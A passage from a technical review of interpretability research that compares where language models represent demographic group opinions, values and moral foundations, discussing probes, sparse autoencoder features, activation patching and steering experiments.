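$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

TopK keeps the 100 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. A decoder then rebuilds $a$ from $z$, and training makes the result as close to $a$ as possible. Because at most 100 features can be active at once, each has a good chance of representing something a person can recognise.

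The training data were 69,042 SubPOP prompts, and the vectors came from the tokens that name the group. The researchers then scored how well each feature detects each group. Precision $P$ is the share of prompts activating the feature that mention the group, recall $R$ is the share of prompts mentioning the group that activate the feature, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

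With 22 equally common groups, a feature that is active on every prompt has perfect recall but a precision of 1/22, so its F1 score is 0.09. A feature that is active on all prompts about the South and half of those about the Northeast scores 0.80. According to the machine-generated summary of the paper, layers 10 to 16 contain many features with scores near 1. The abstract confirms that some features respond selectively to particular groups but gives no layer numbers.

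These layers nearly coincide with the rise in the probes' depth curve. But a score near 1 only means that the feature detects a mention of the group, which is much easier than predicting the group's opinions. The vectors come from the tokens that name the group, so a head could copy the name into its output. A feature could detect "Muslims" perfectly and have no influence on the model's answers about immigration. The concentration of such features in the middle layers is more informative, because the name is available to the heads at every layer.

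### Heads compared with the residual stream

Geometric fidelity is stricter than F1 because it requires groups with similar opinions to have similar vectors. Robbani measured it for 169 groups, each with at least 30 respondents in a poll. The groups fall into six types, including 18 combinations of age and party and 33 of education and income. The 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B were 1,024 attention heads, 33 points along the residual stream and 32 MLP outputs.

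| Traits that define the groups | Best point in the residual stream | Best head | Best head, corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

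The best of 1,024 heads has an unfair advantage over the best of 33 points, so Robbani also corrected both for selection in the same way. The heads still scored higher in five of the six types. For education and income, the scores were close, at 0.54 against 0.51. Heads also have shorter vectors (128 numbers instead of 4,096), which might suit the measure, so Robbani projected the residual stream onto 1,024 random sets of 128 dimensions. These projections scored about the same as the full residual stream, so shorter vectors do not explain why the heads scored higher.

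The residual stream includes every head's output, so cosine distance can hide the contribution of one informative head among all the others. A comparison based on cosine distance therefore doesn't show that the residual stream contains less information about groups than the heads do.

The information is also spread across many heads. For age and party, and for education and income, 84–92% of all heads had a fidelity above 0.3, compared with only 5% for race and religion.

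The best heads for the six types range from layer 8 to layer 28. Race and religion is the only type whose average rises with each quarter of the network. Its values are low enough that the rise could be noise, but they show no peak in the middle.

### A head in layer 11 and another near the top

Head 16 in layer 11 had significant fidelity for all six types, ranging from 0.33 to 0.67. Robbani noticed it because it appeared repeatedly among the ten best heads for different types, so the choice was not fully independent. Because of survey noise and differences between prompt wordings, even a perfect match would score at most 0.84 to 0.96. The head reached 39–74% of that limit.

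Some of its fidelity comes from the similarity of the words that describe the groups. After controlling for this, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.59 for five types, but for race and religion it was 0.23, which could be due to chance. Results for types involving race also depended more on the prompt's wording. The best head for race and religion scored 0.45 with one wording and 0.16 with another.

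These figures come from prompts that describe a group without asking a survey question. When the prompt included a question and the vectors were taken just before the answer, fidelity fell from 0.67 to 0.39 for age and party, from 0.60 to 0.23 for religion and party, and from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. For race and religion, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. The orderly arrangement of groups in prompts without a question is therefore weak evidence about the vectors from which the model answers.

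Robbani repeated the measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Heads again did better than the residual stream, and combinations with race were again mostly weaker. But the comparable head was number 9 in layer 33, more than nine tenths of the way through the model, compared with layer 11 in Mistral-7B, a little over a third of the way through. The Qwen head scored 0.35 to 0.58 on five of the types. The same head stood out in two versions of the model further trained to simulate human behaviour, and that training hardly changed the fidelity.

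The depth of a single prominent head therefore does not generalize from one model family to another. A head in layer 33 may also be passing on group information that earlier layers computed, so its position does not show where the information first appeared.

### Swapping the features of two groups

Jahanparast and colleagues tested whether their features affect the answers by swapping them between groups. Suppose the prompt names the South, and the aim is to get the answers the model would give for the Northeast. The procedure has four steps:

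1. Run the prompt for each region and record the features, $z_S$ for the South and $z_N$ for the Northeast.
2. Find each region's top features, which have an F1 score above 0.7 and are more than ten times as active for that region as for the other regions.
3. Start from $z_S$, set the South's top features to zero, and set each of the Northeast's top features to its value in $z_N$ multiplied by a factor $\delta$.
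4. Decode the result, put it in place of the heads' original outputs, and let the model finish its run.

The score is an improvement ratio:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_N, \tilde\pi)}{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_N, \hat\pi_S)}$$

Here $\hat\pi_S$ and $\hat\pi_N$ are the model's ordinary answer distributions for the two regions, and $\tilde\pi$ is its distribution after the swap. A ratio of 1 means the swap exactly reproduced the answer distribution for the Northeast, and 0 means it brought the model no closer to that distribution.

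According to the summary, the ratio averaged 0.44 over 17 directions, each from one group to another. It was 0.942 from people who did not finish high school to college graduates, and 0.893 from household incomes under $30,000 to incomes over $100,000. The ratio was 0.633 from Protestants to atheists but only 0.372 in reverse, a difference the summary links to the number of selective features each group has. Ideological groups had too few selective features to include. The abstract confirms that changing the features alters the model's answers, but it does not give these figures.

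An average of 0.44 sounds like nearly half the distance, but it is probably less. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. If the swap moves the answers a fraction $f$ of the way in a straight line from one group's to the other's, then

$$\text{ratio} \approx 1 - (1-f)^2$$

so a ratio of 0.44 corresponds to about a quarter of the way, and 0.942 to about three quarters.

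Swapping features only in layers 9 to 18 gave 95% of the effect of swapping them in all layers. This fits the idea that group information enters the answer through the middle layers, but the method makes that result more likely because it swaps only highly selective features. Most of these are in layers 10 to 16, so there may have been little to swap in other layers.

The amplification matters more for interpreting the experiment. The researchers tried values of 5, 10, 15 and 25 for $\delta$, chose the one that worked best on a fifth of the data, and reported results on the rest. The Northeast's features were therefore at least five times as active as in an ordinary prompt about the Northeast. If these features accounted for most of the effect of naming a region, they should have changed the answers without amplification. The experiment shows that the features can change the answers, but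 not how much they do so in normal use.

### Changing the identity in the prompt

Robbani began with a simpler test, which was to replace the whole identity in the prompt. Let $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ be the model's answers for two groups, and $p_B$ the real answers of group B. The test measures how much closer the model gets to $p_B$ when the prompt names the right group:

$$\mathrm{WD}(\hat p_A, p_B) - \mathrm{WD}(\hat p_B, p_B)$$

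Naming the right group reduced the model's error by an average of about 0.004, less than 2% of its total error of about 0.37. On one question, the answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for those groups differed by only 1.7.

This measure can understate how much the answers changed, because it counts only changes that bring them closer to group B's real answers. In another test with different questions, Robbani reports how far the predicted distribution moved as a percentage of the error. It moved 3.2% for Mistral-7B and 3.9% for an instruction-tuned version. In the original model, the movement varied by type, from 1.0% for education and income to 9.2% for race and ideology. The tuned model was less accurate overall, but its small movements were more often in the right direction. Its answer for a group was closer to that group's real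 answers than to the other group's in 64% of pairs.

All of these results use the probabilities of the answer letters, so the group named in the prompt might affect free text more.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. The requests signalled a user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and the study recorded how each cue changed the answers of three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The changes depended more on the type of cue than on the race it signalled. They correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but at only about 0.66 between different types of cue for users of the same race.

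On those questions, however, the right advice does not depend on race, so a good model should treat the groups alike, whereas doing so in a survey simulation is an error. The result is still a reason for caution about group features found with only one kind of prompt, since a feature that responds to "Black" may not respond to a name or dialect.

### Patching the heads of one layer

Robbani then used activation patching to find where in Mistral-7B the small effect of identity arises. Robbani first replaced the outputs of one to three heads at the last token, which had no effect. In the main experiment, the prompt opened with a multiple-choice question about the respondent's identity and an answer letter, such as "B". Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer at that letter with those from a prompt about another group. Attention heads in later layers could then carry the change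 to the rest of the prompt.

Each type had 12 pairs of groups, with 20 questions for each pair, chosen because the two groups' real answers differed most. The score was again how much closer the model's answers came to those the other group really gave. Robbani had singled out layer 11 from the fidelity results before patching every layer in turn, so the results at that layer need no correction for choosing the best of 32:

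| Traits that define the groups | Fidelity | Effect of changing the identity in the prompt | p-value for patching layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

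The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce such a consistent effect. Questions about the same pair of groups are not independent, so Robbani averaged the results for each pair, which left 12 values for each type, and compared the result with all 4,096 ways of flipping their signs. Only the effect for race and ideology remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For that type, patching layer 11 produced 42% of the effect of changing the identity in the prompt.

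The effects did not increase with fidelity across the six types. Race and ideology had one of the lowest fidelities but the clearest effect. Education and income had one of the highest fidelities and the largest effect from changing the identity in the prompt, but no single layer produced an effect distinguishable from noise. This conclusion rests mostly on these two types, because six are too few to estimate a correlation.

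The null results are weaker evidence than the one clear effect. With 12 pairs, the test would often miss a real effect that varied from pair to pair. Patching one layer also leaves in the residual stream any information about the original group that earlier layers added, and later heads can add more. If several layers carry the same information, replacing the output of one may change little. Robbani patched layers 11 and 18 together for age and party and found almost the same result as for layer 11 alone, but did not try this for education and income.

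Patching only head 16 of layer 11 did not move the answers closer to the survey for any of the three types tested. For race and religion, it moved them slightly further away on average, and it did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. When Robbani shuffled the numbers in the replacement vector, the answers changed twice as much but in no consistent direction, so the harm did not come simply from disrupting the head. Head 16 is therefore a poor place to steer the model, even though it arranges groups much as the survey does.

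Amplification did not help here either. Robbani's formula replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x + \alpha(d - x)$$

where $d$ is the activation for the other group. With $\alpha = 1$ this gives $d$, but with $\alpha = 5$ it gives $5d - 4x$, far beyond anything in the two prompts. At that strength, patching layer 11 moved the answers away from the survey in all three types tested. Jahanparast and colleagues amplified only selected features, which may have caused less disruption.

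### Two different targets

Jahanparast and colleagues measured how far the model's answers moved towards its own answers for another group, whereas Robbani measured how far they moved towards that group's real answers. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of Southerners and 82% of Northeasterners favour a policy, and the true figure for the Northeast is 55%. Swapping features changes the model's answer for the South from 80% to 81.5%. The improvement ratio is about 0.93, close to perfect. But the answer is now 26.5 points from the Northeast's real figure instead of 25, so it is slightly worse on Robbani's measure.

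In both sets of results, changing the heads reproduces part of the effect of changing the group name in the prompt. Robbani's clearest patching effect was 42% as large, and the average feature swap seems to cover about a quarter of the distance between the model's answers for two groups. Robbani also found that changing the group name does very little to make the answers more accurate.

This may also help explain why education and income were so easy to steer. The improvement ratio divides by the difference between the model's answers for the two groups, so if the model barely distinguishes them, a tiny change is enough for a high ratio. In one of Robbani's tests, changing the identity moved the answers least for education and income, but in the other it moved them most, so this explanation remains a guess.

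The studies' interventions also differ in strength and in the number of layers they change. The feature swap amplified its features and, when limited to layers 9 to 18, acted on up to ten layers at once, while the patching results in the table come from one layer without amplification. The results would be much easier to compare if the feature swap were scored against real survey answers with $\delta$ set to 1.

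Recognising a group and acting on it may also depend on different features. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed selected sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma-2-9B. This reduced demographic bias without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups.

### Personas and race cues at other depths

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) located personas in much later layers than the group features. They gave three 32-layer models statements that matched or did not match a persona, such as a political conservative or an extravert, and compared the vectors at the last token. The vectors for the two sets of statements were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31, counting from 0. In Llama 3 8B, the separation was usually clearest in the last layer.

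Much of this increase may come from the size of the vectors, which usually grow as layers add to the residual stream. For agreeableness, the distance between the centres of the two sets in Llama 3 8B rose from 0.40 in layer 1 to 27.6 in layer 31. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between sets and so does not depend on their scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. The silhouette score for conscientiousness was already 0.64 in layer 1. The statements also express a persona's views directly, whereas a survey prompt only names a group, so the model must infer the group's views. Cintas and colleagues did not test whether the vectors affect what the model writes.

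Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found race information in the final layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes only on the last layer and searched only the last four MLP blocks for neurons aligned with those probes, so the study cannot show where race first appears. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classed 395 of 537 White patients as Asian from clinical notes that mentioned only the patient's language or country. Setting neurons associated with explicit race labels to strongly negative values corrected about 80% of the errors tested. But the chosen neurons promote words such as "Asian", and the task was to answer with one of those words, so suppressing those neurons could have blocked the word without changing how the model represented the patient.

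Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), cited by Robbani, found that even indirect cues produce linear representations of socio-demographic traits.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how a persona's name affects the model's answer. They told Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model, to answer factual multiple-choice questions as a certain kind of student, such as an "Asian student" or a "good student". For questions that the model answered correctly as one student but wrongly as another, they replaced activations in the wrong run with those from the correct run.

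The MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 and the attention heads in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. In the first MLP block, patching only the word that distinguished the personas had nearly as large an effect as patching every position, but that effect quickly faded in later blocks. Poonia and Jain conclude that the first MLP blocks turn the word into a richer representation, which attention heads in the middle layers then use. Five heads in layers 9 to 13 consistently attended more to words for race than to words for the other identities.

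This route is consistent with the role of middle-layer heads in the feature swaps, although layers 9 to 11 of 16 are at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.69, later than the group features in the 32-layer models. The persona may have little effect on the model's behaviour, since changing it altered the average probability of the correct answer across all the questions by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. The patching experiments used only questions where changing the persona turned a right answer into a wrong one.

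## Where values, moral judgements and preferences are represented

Studies of values, moral judgements and preferences may find them at different depths in a model, because information that is enough to identify the values in a case may not be enough to judge it or choose an outcome. For example, one of the 300 moral dilemmas in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. A model could be asked to identify the values involved, which are care and authority, to judge whether the nurse acted rightly, or to choose between the outcomes in the nurse's place.

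### Probes trained on descriptions of values

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 related sentences and 400 unrelated ones. A model explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the MLP block's output at each token.

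The correlation between predicted and actual scores rose through the early layers, peaked, and then fell or fluctuated. The best layer varied a good deal between models:

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 8 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 0.69 |

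Zhang and colleagues place the peak in the middle layers. That describes four of the models well, Qwen3-8B loosely and Gemma not at all.

The training texts made the task fairly easy, because every relevant sentence had to name the value, while the unrelated ones described things like children playing beside a pond. A probe for patriotism could do well by detecting that word and the words that usually surround it. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on stories about concrete events. For instance, a story about children who spend hours deciphering a hidden diary should score high for curiosity even if it never uses the word. In all six models, the probes scored stories about their own value higher than stories about the others. This is good evidence that they detect more than the value's name, although some of the stories do include it.

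In another test, meant to cover decisions, the model had to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value", and the probes were applied to its reply. Such a reply is likely to discuss values openly, which makes it more like the training texts than like a decision.

### When steering works and when it seems to fail

Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probes' directions. They used the probes' depth curves to choose the layers for each value, which were layers 14 to 17 in Llama 3 8B and 23 to 26 in Qwen3-8B.

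Steering changed how the models classified events. In one story, a baker gives soldiers an extra bun because his own son is in the service. Qwen3-8B normally answered that this was unrelated to patriotism, but after steering at layer 23 it answered that it was related. Steering also changed which actions the models chose. One scenario described a dinner with a friend from a country that had tense relations with the home country. Without steering, Llama 3 8B chose to discuss the conflict openly. After steering towards patriotism, it chose to talk about common ground and the home country's good points.

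With abstract descriptions of values, steering had no visible effect on whether the model called a text relevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, or that they lie in a region where small pushes do little. The selection of texts may explain the result more simply. The models were nearly certain about most abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the events about which the models were too certain. Suppose that the probability of "relevant" is

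$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and that steering adds 2 to $z$. An event with $z = 0$ moves from 50% to 88%. If half of the abstract texts have $z = 6$ and half have $z = -6$, the same push moves their average only from 50% to 51%. Comparing the changes in $z$ would show whether abstract values really resist steering.

The direction that detects a value can also change answers about events and choices. The researchers steered only near the layer where the probe performed best, so they did not measure how steering's effect varies across layers, and we can conclude little about whether detection and steering work best at the same layer.

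Steering that only made the model more likely to answer "A" could also look like a change of preference, because the prompt for writing the dilemmas asked for the action that fits the value to be option A. This applies unless the order was later mixed. The letter can also differ from the option the model describes. When asked whether to accept a free dessert, Llama 3 8B without steering answered "A" and then gave the text of option B. Reversing the options and steering with random directions would rule out a bias toward the letter.

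### Attention heads for harmless, honest and helpful answers

Judging a response takes more than recognising its topic, since a harmful and a harmless reply can both be about poison. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, looked for attention heads that distinguish good responses from bad ones in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They used six dimensions, of which harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness are values in the usual sense, while complexity, verbosity and coherence are closer to style.

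The researchers gave a model a question and an answer, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each head on each dimension, such as harmlessness or verbosity. The labels came from existing datasets. For harmlessness, the positive examples were the responses that human raters had preferred. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads reached an accuracy above 0.8 for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. More heads could detect verbosity and complexity, perhaps because these are surface features of a text. In all the models, the best heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers, but the paper gives no layer numbers in its text.

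To test whether the heads matter, the researchers almost silenced the top 15% for each dimension and had another model judge the answers. These are the shares of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that passed:

| Dimension | Intact model | Random heads silenced | Top heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
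| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones for the first four dimensions, but it is less clear that they are specific to values. Fifteen percent of this model's 1,024 heads is about 154, far more than the few with high accuracy, and removing that many can damage an answer in other ways. Without its harmlessness heads, Qwen3-8B began writing a plan for a lottery scam but soon repeated the same sentence over and over. The judge also counted refusals as harmless, so the harmlessness score mainly measures refusal.

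Ma and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text. On one collection of texts, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 10.14 with all heads intact, with the selected heads silenced and with random heads silenced. The other models' perplexities were also identical across the three conditions. Silencing many heads should change perplexity at least a little, so the masking may not have taken effect in that test.

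### How far the values overlap

The same attention heads often rank highly for several values. Ma and colleagues compared the top 15% of heads for each value in Llama 3.1 8B, which is 154 heads per value. Harmlessness and honesty shared 95 heads, helpfulness and honesty shared 89, and harmlessness and helpfulness shared 86. If the rankings were unrelated, each pair would share about 23. Their theoretical argument for steering several values at once assumes that few heads are shared, which does not fit these counts.

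Two values that share a head can still have different directions within it. The average angle between the directions for harmlessness and honesty was 94°, so moving along one hardly affects the other. For harmlessness and helpfulness it was 64°, so a push towards one is also a partial push towards the other. None of the average angles was well above 90°, which is what a conflict between two values would produce.

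Aligning Llama 3.1 8B by training only its honesty heads would also change more than half of its harmlessness heads, though the near-right angles suggest that an update could in principle leave harmlessness unchanged. Ma and colleagues steered value heads while the models ran instead of training them, and the gains were modest. Honest answers rose from 62% to 69% in Yi-1.5-9B, and helpful ones from 85% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B. When they steered all six dimensions of Qwen3-8B together, harmlessness fell from 0.66 to 0.60 on one dataset while honesty rose from 0.68 to 0.70.

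Their comparison with two training methods was a weak test of training because each method got only one step of parameter updates. Even so, on one dataset both methods beat steering on helpfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.66 against 0.58. Silencing these heads shows that a model needs them, but not whether training them alone would be enough.

### Moral foundations from the first layer to the last

Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, added later, liberty. Two studies seem to disagree completely about how deep in a model these foundations are represented.

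Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers, to distinguish sentences about each moral foundation from matched neutral sentences. The probes were well above chance at the first layer (layer 0), and for every foundation they reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer. Each foundation's test set had only eight pairs of sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

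Averaging explains much of the early success. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors of all $T$ tokens before applying the probe, and for a linear probe

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x(t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot x(t)$$

The probe's score is therefore an average of scores for single tokens. At the first layer, these scores depend mostly on the words themselves, so the probe can succeed by recognising moral vocabulary. The dataset's filters included a keyword scan, but this cannot remove every word that is more common in moral sentences.

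The directions of the probes stabilised at a later layer than their accuracy. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled data, the directions varied noticeably in layers 0 to 5 and were stable from about layer 6. From there on, the directions for different foundations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 at layer 7 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The model thus represents the foundations as distinct but related. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that they may share emotional force rather than morality.

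In the other study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the residual stream at the last token of short scenarios. For each moral foundation, they subtracted the average vector for breaches of social convention from the average for that foundation. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that foundation lay further along the resulting direction than posts about social convention.

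In several models, including Qwen2.5-7B and the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the separation grew steadily across the layers and peaked at the last one. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B it appeared mainly in the last few layers, and for fairness it was reversed. Moral concerns were also much harder to distinguish in real posts than in constructed sentences. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average AUC of 0.66 on the posts, even with the best layer chosen for each foundation. Nearly perfect probe results on matched sentences may therefore overstate how well a model's vectors distinguish moral concerns in ordinary writing.

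### Features and steering for moral foundations

Yu and colleagues also looked for the sparse autoencoder features that best matched each foundation's direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the match was closest at layer 19 in the base version and layer 15 in the tuned one. In the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the match was close at layer 3, weak from layer 7 to layer 15, and closest at layer 23. In Qwen3-30B, it was closest at layer 39, near the end.

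The difference between families may be real, but the autoencoders came from different developers and had different training texts and numbers of features. A better autoencoder at one layer could produce a peak by itself. The researchers also sampled only every fourth layer.

To steer the models, they added the direction for one moral foundation at a single layer and measured the change in the model's ratings on a moral questionnaire. Giving these ratings is closer to moral judgement than sorting posts is. Steering had the largest effect at layer 14 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 in the tuned Mistral-7B, layer 31 in the base Mistral-7B and layer 3 in the tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

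Which layers appear most effective depends on how one measures the size of a push. Vectors in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a push of fixed length is a larger fraction of an early vector than of a late one. Suppose that the typical vector length is 10 at layer 10 and 60 at layer 28, and that a push of length 1 changes the rating by 0.2 at layer 10 and by 0.1 at layer 28. Layer 10 is then twice as effective per unit of length. Relative to vector length, the effects are $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ and $0.1 \times 60 = 6$, so layer 28 is three times as effective. Yu and colleagues used fixed length because measuring pushes as fractions would favour late layers, but fixed length favours early ones, which might help explain the choice of layer 3 in Qwen.

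They report that ratings rose in proportion to the push for 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. But they searched the layers for one where the response was positive and nearly linear, which makes this result weaker evidence than it sounds. Small pushes in almost any direction tend to have nearly linear effects, and a random direction should raise the rating at many layers. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random directions would be more informative.

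Their test on a second questionnaire avoids most of this problem because they chose the layer without looking at that questionnaire's results. They steered each of the 14 models along the difference between care and authority and checked six outcomes, such as whether benevolence rose and conformity fell. The outcomes changed in the predicted direction in 76% of the 84 cases, which supports a link between moral foundations and broader values. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models, fewer than expected by chance.

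### Value neurons and expressed preferences

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz organised basic human values into ten types within four broad groups: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons (the intermediate units of the MLP blocks) that correspond to these groups.

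They told a model to adopt a value or its opposite and then answer questions about everyday situations. For each neuron they computed

$$\delta = p^+ - p^-$$

where $p^+$ is the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron was active, and $p^-$ the share of prompts with its opposite. They kept neurons for which the difference exceeded 3 percentage points in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, these made up less than 0.4% of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, and most were around layer 15 for all four groups of values.

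The prompts contained long descriptions of a value, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording rather than the value. In an editing experiment, Su and colleagues strengthened the neurons for a value, suppressed those for its opposite, and scored how strongly the model's answers expressed the value. Editing more of the selected neurons changed the scores more, while editing the same number of random neurons hardly changed them. Lowering the threshold to include more neurons also made the text worse. The neurons can influence the values expressed in an answer, but the study edited them as a set and did not compare the effects of editing different layers.

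A model may use different mechanisms to express a value when instructed to than when it does so by default. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) collects pairs of responses, one with an instruction to prioritise a Schwartz value and one without, then sorts neurons into those used in both cases and those used in only one. Su and colleagues used only instructions to find their neurons, so they may have missed some that matter for default behaviour.

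Neither kind of expression directly measures preference between outcomes. A more direct method is to have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and fit a utility to each one. In one common model of choice, outcome $i$ has an average utility $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, trained probes to predict such utilities from a model's activations. The target of these probes depends on what the model chooses, whereas a value probe's target depends on what a text is about. "Ten people recover from malaria" and "ten people die of malaria" both concern care, but they should have very different utilities.

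### One model, several depths

The results are easiest to compare in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models, which several of these researchers studied:

| Measurement | Layer with the strongest result |
|---|---|
| Probes for descriptions of values (Zhang and colleagues) | 14 |
| Neurons that distinguish a value from its opposite (Su and colleagues) | about 15 |
| Features that match moral foundations (Yu and colleagues) | 15 tuned, 19 base |
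| Steering of a moral questionnaire (Yu and colleagues) | 14 |
| Separation of Reddit posts, tuned model (Yu and colleagues) | last few layers |

Four of the five measurements fall between layers 14 and 19, close to the depth at which group opinions become readable in models of this size. This agreement is somewhat informative because the methods differ so much, although two of the four results come from the same study and use the same directions.

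The Reddit result probably differs because of which activations the researchers measured. A value signal can peak at layer 14 in the MLP outputs, which contain only what that layer adds, and remain readable in the residual stream through the final layer. Using the last token matters too, because information from the whole post has to reach that token, whereas an average over tokens includes every word from the first layer. This also accounts for most of the contrast with Reblitz-Richardson's first-layer result, although the models and texts differ as well.

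The agreement is weaker outside Llama. In Qwen models, the best probes of Zhang and colleagues and the closest features of Yu and colleagues both come later than in Llama, at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.69 and about 0.8 respectively. Because two methods agree, a real difference between the families is more likely. But the most effective steering layer in the tuned Qwen2.5-7B was near the beginning, and Gemma's best probe was at a fifth of its depth. "The middle layers" is therefore a fair summary for Llama 3 8B but not for open models in general.

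### Why detecting a value does not show that a model holds it

A language model trained on novels, court reports and sermons needs to represent concepts such as cruelty to predict the next word in those texts, however the model itself behaves. A probe for honesty should respond to defences of lying as well as condemnations of it, because both are about honesty.

Steering can have the same limitation. One of the stories by Zhang and colleagues describes a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego. Qwen3-8B normally answered that the text was unrelated to courage. When steered towards courage, it answered that the text was related, because the text contrasts courage with ego. The steering made the concept more prominent without making the model braver. A value's vector can also be close to words associated with that value. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models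 through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reads vectors through the unembedding at layer 31 of Llama 3 8B. The vector for achievement gives words such as "perseverance", and the one for hedonism gives "indulge" and "treats".

Results from base models also suggest that separability measures how a model organises moral language, rather than its commitment to particular values. Yu and colleagues found directions for all five moral foundations in all seven base models, even though base models will continue a racist speech as readily as a charity appeal. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B made every foundation harder to separate at the layer where the base model had separated it best. If separability measured commitment, that training would have weakened the model's commitment to all five foundations, including care and fairness.

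Evidence that a model holds a value would have to come from choices that favour the value without an instruction to do so, across different wordings, and even when this sets back other goals. *Steering Geometry* (2026) proposes a test for part of this pattern. In Schwartz's theory, some values support each other and others conflict, so strengthening one value should also strengthen compatible values and weaken conflicting ones. If a direction only makes a model use more words about security, there is no reason to expect it to make the model less willing to take risks.

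## How the depth of opinions compares with that of facts, emotions and social knowledge

In Llama models with 8 billion parameters, group opinions, political ideology and values become readable near the middle layers. For other kinds of knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, published figures range from layer 5 for facts about named entities to layer 26 for the emotion in a tweet. Much of this range arises because the studies looked at different tokens and used different tests.

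### How a model recalls a fact

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model should continue with "Paris". Research from 2022 and 2023 describes this in three steps:

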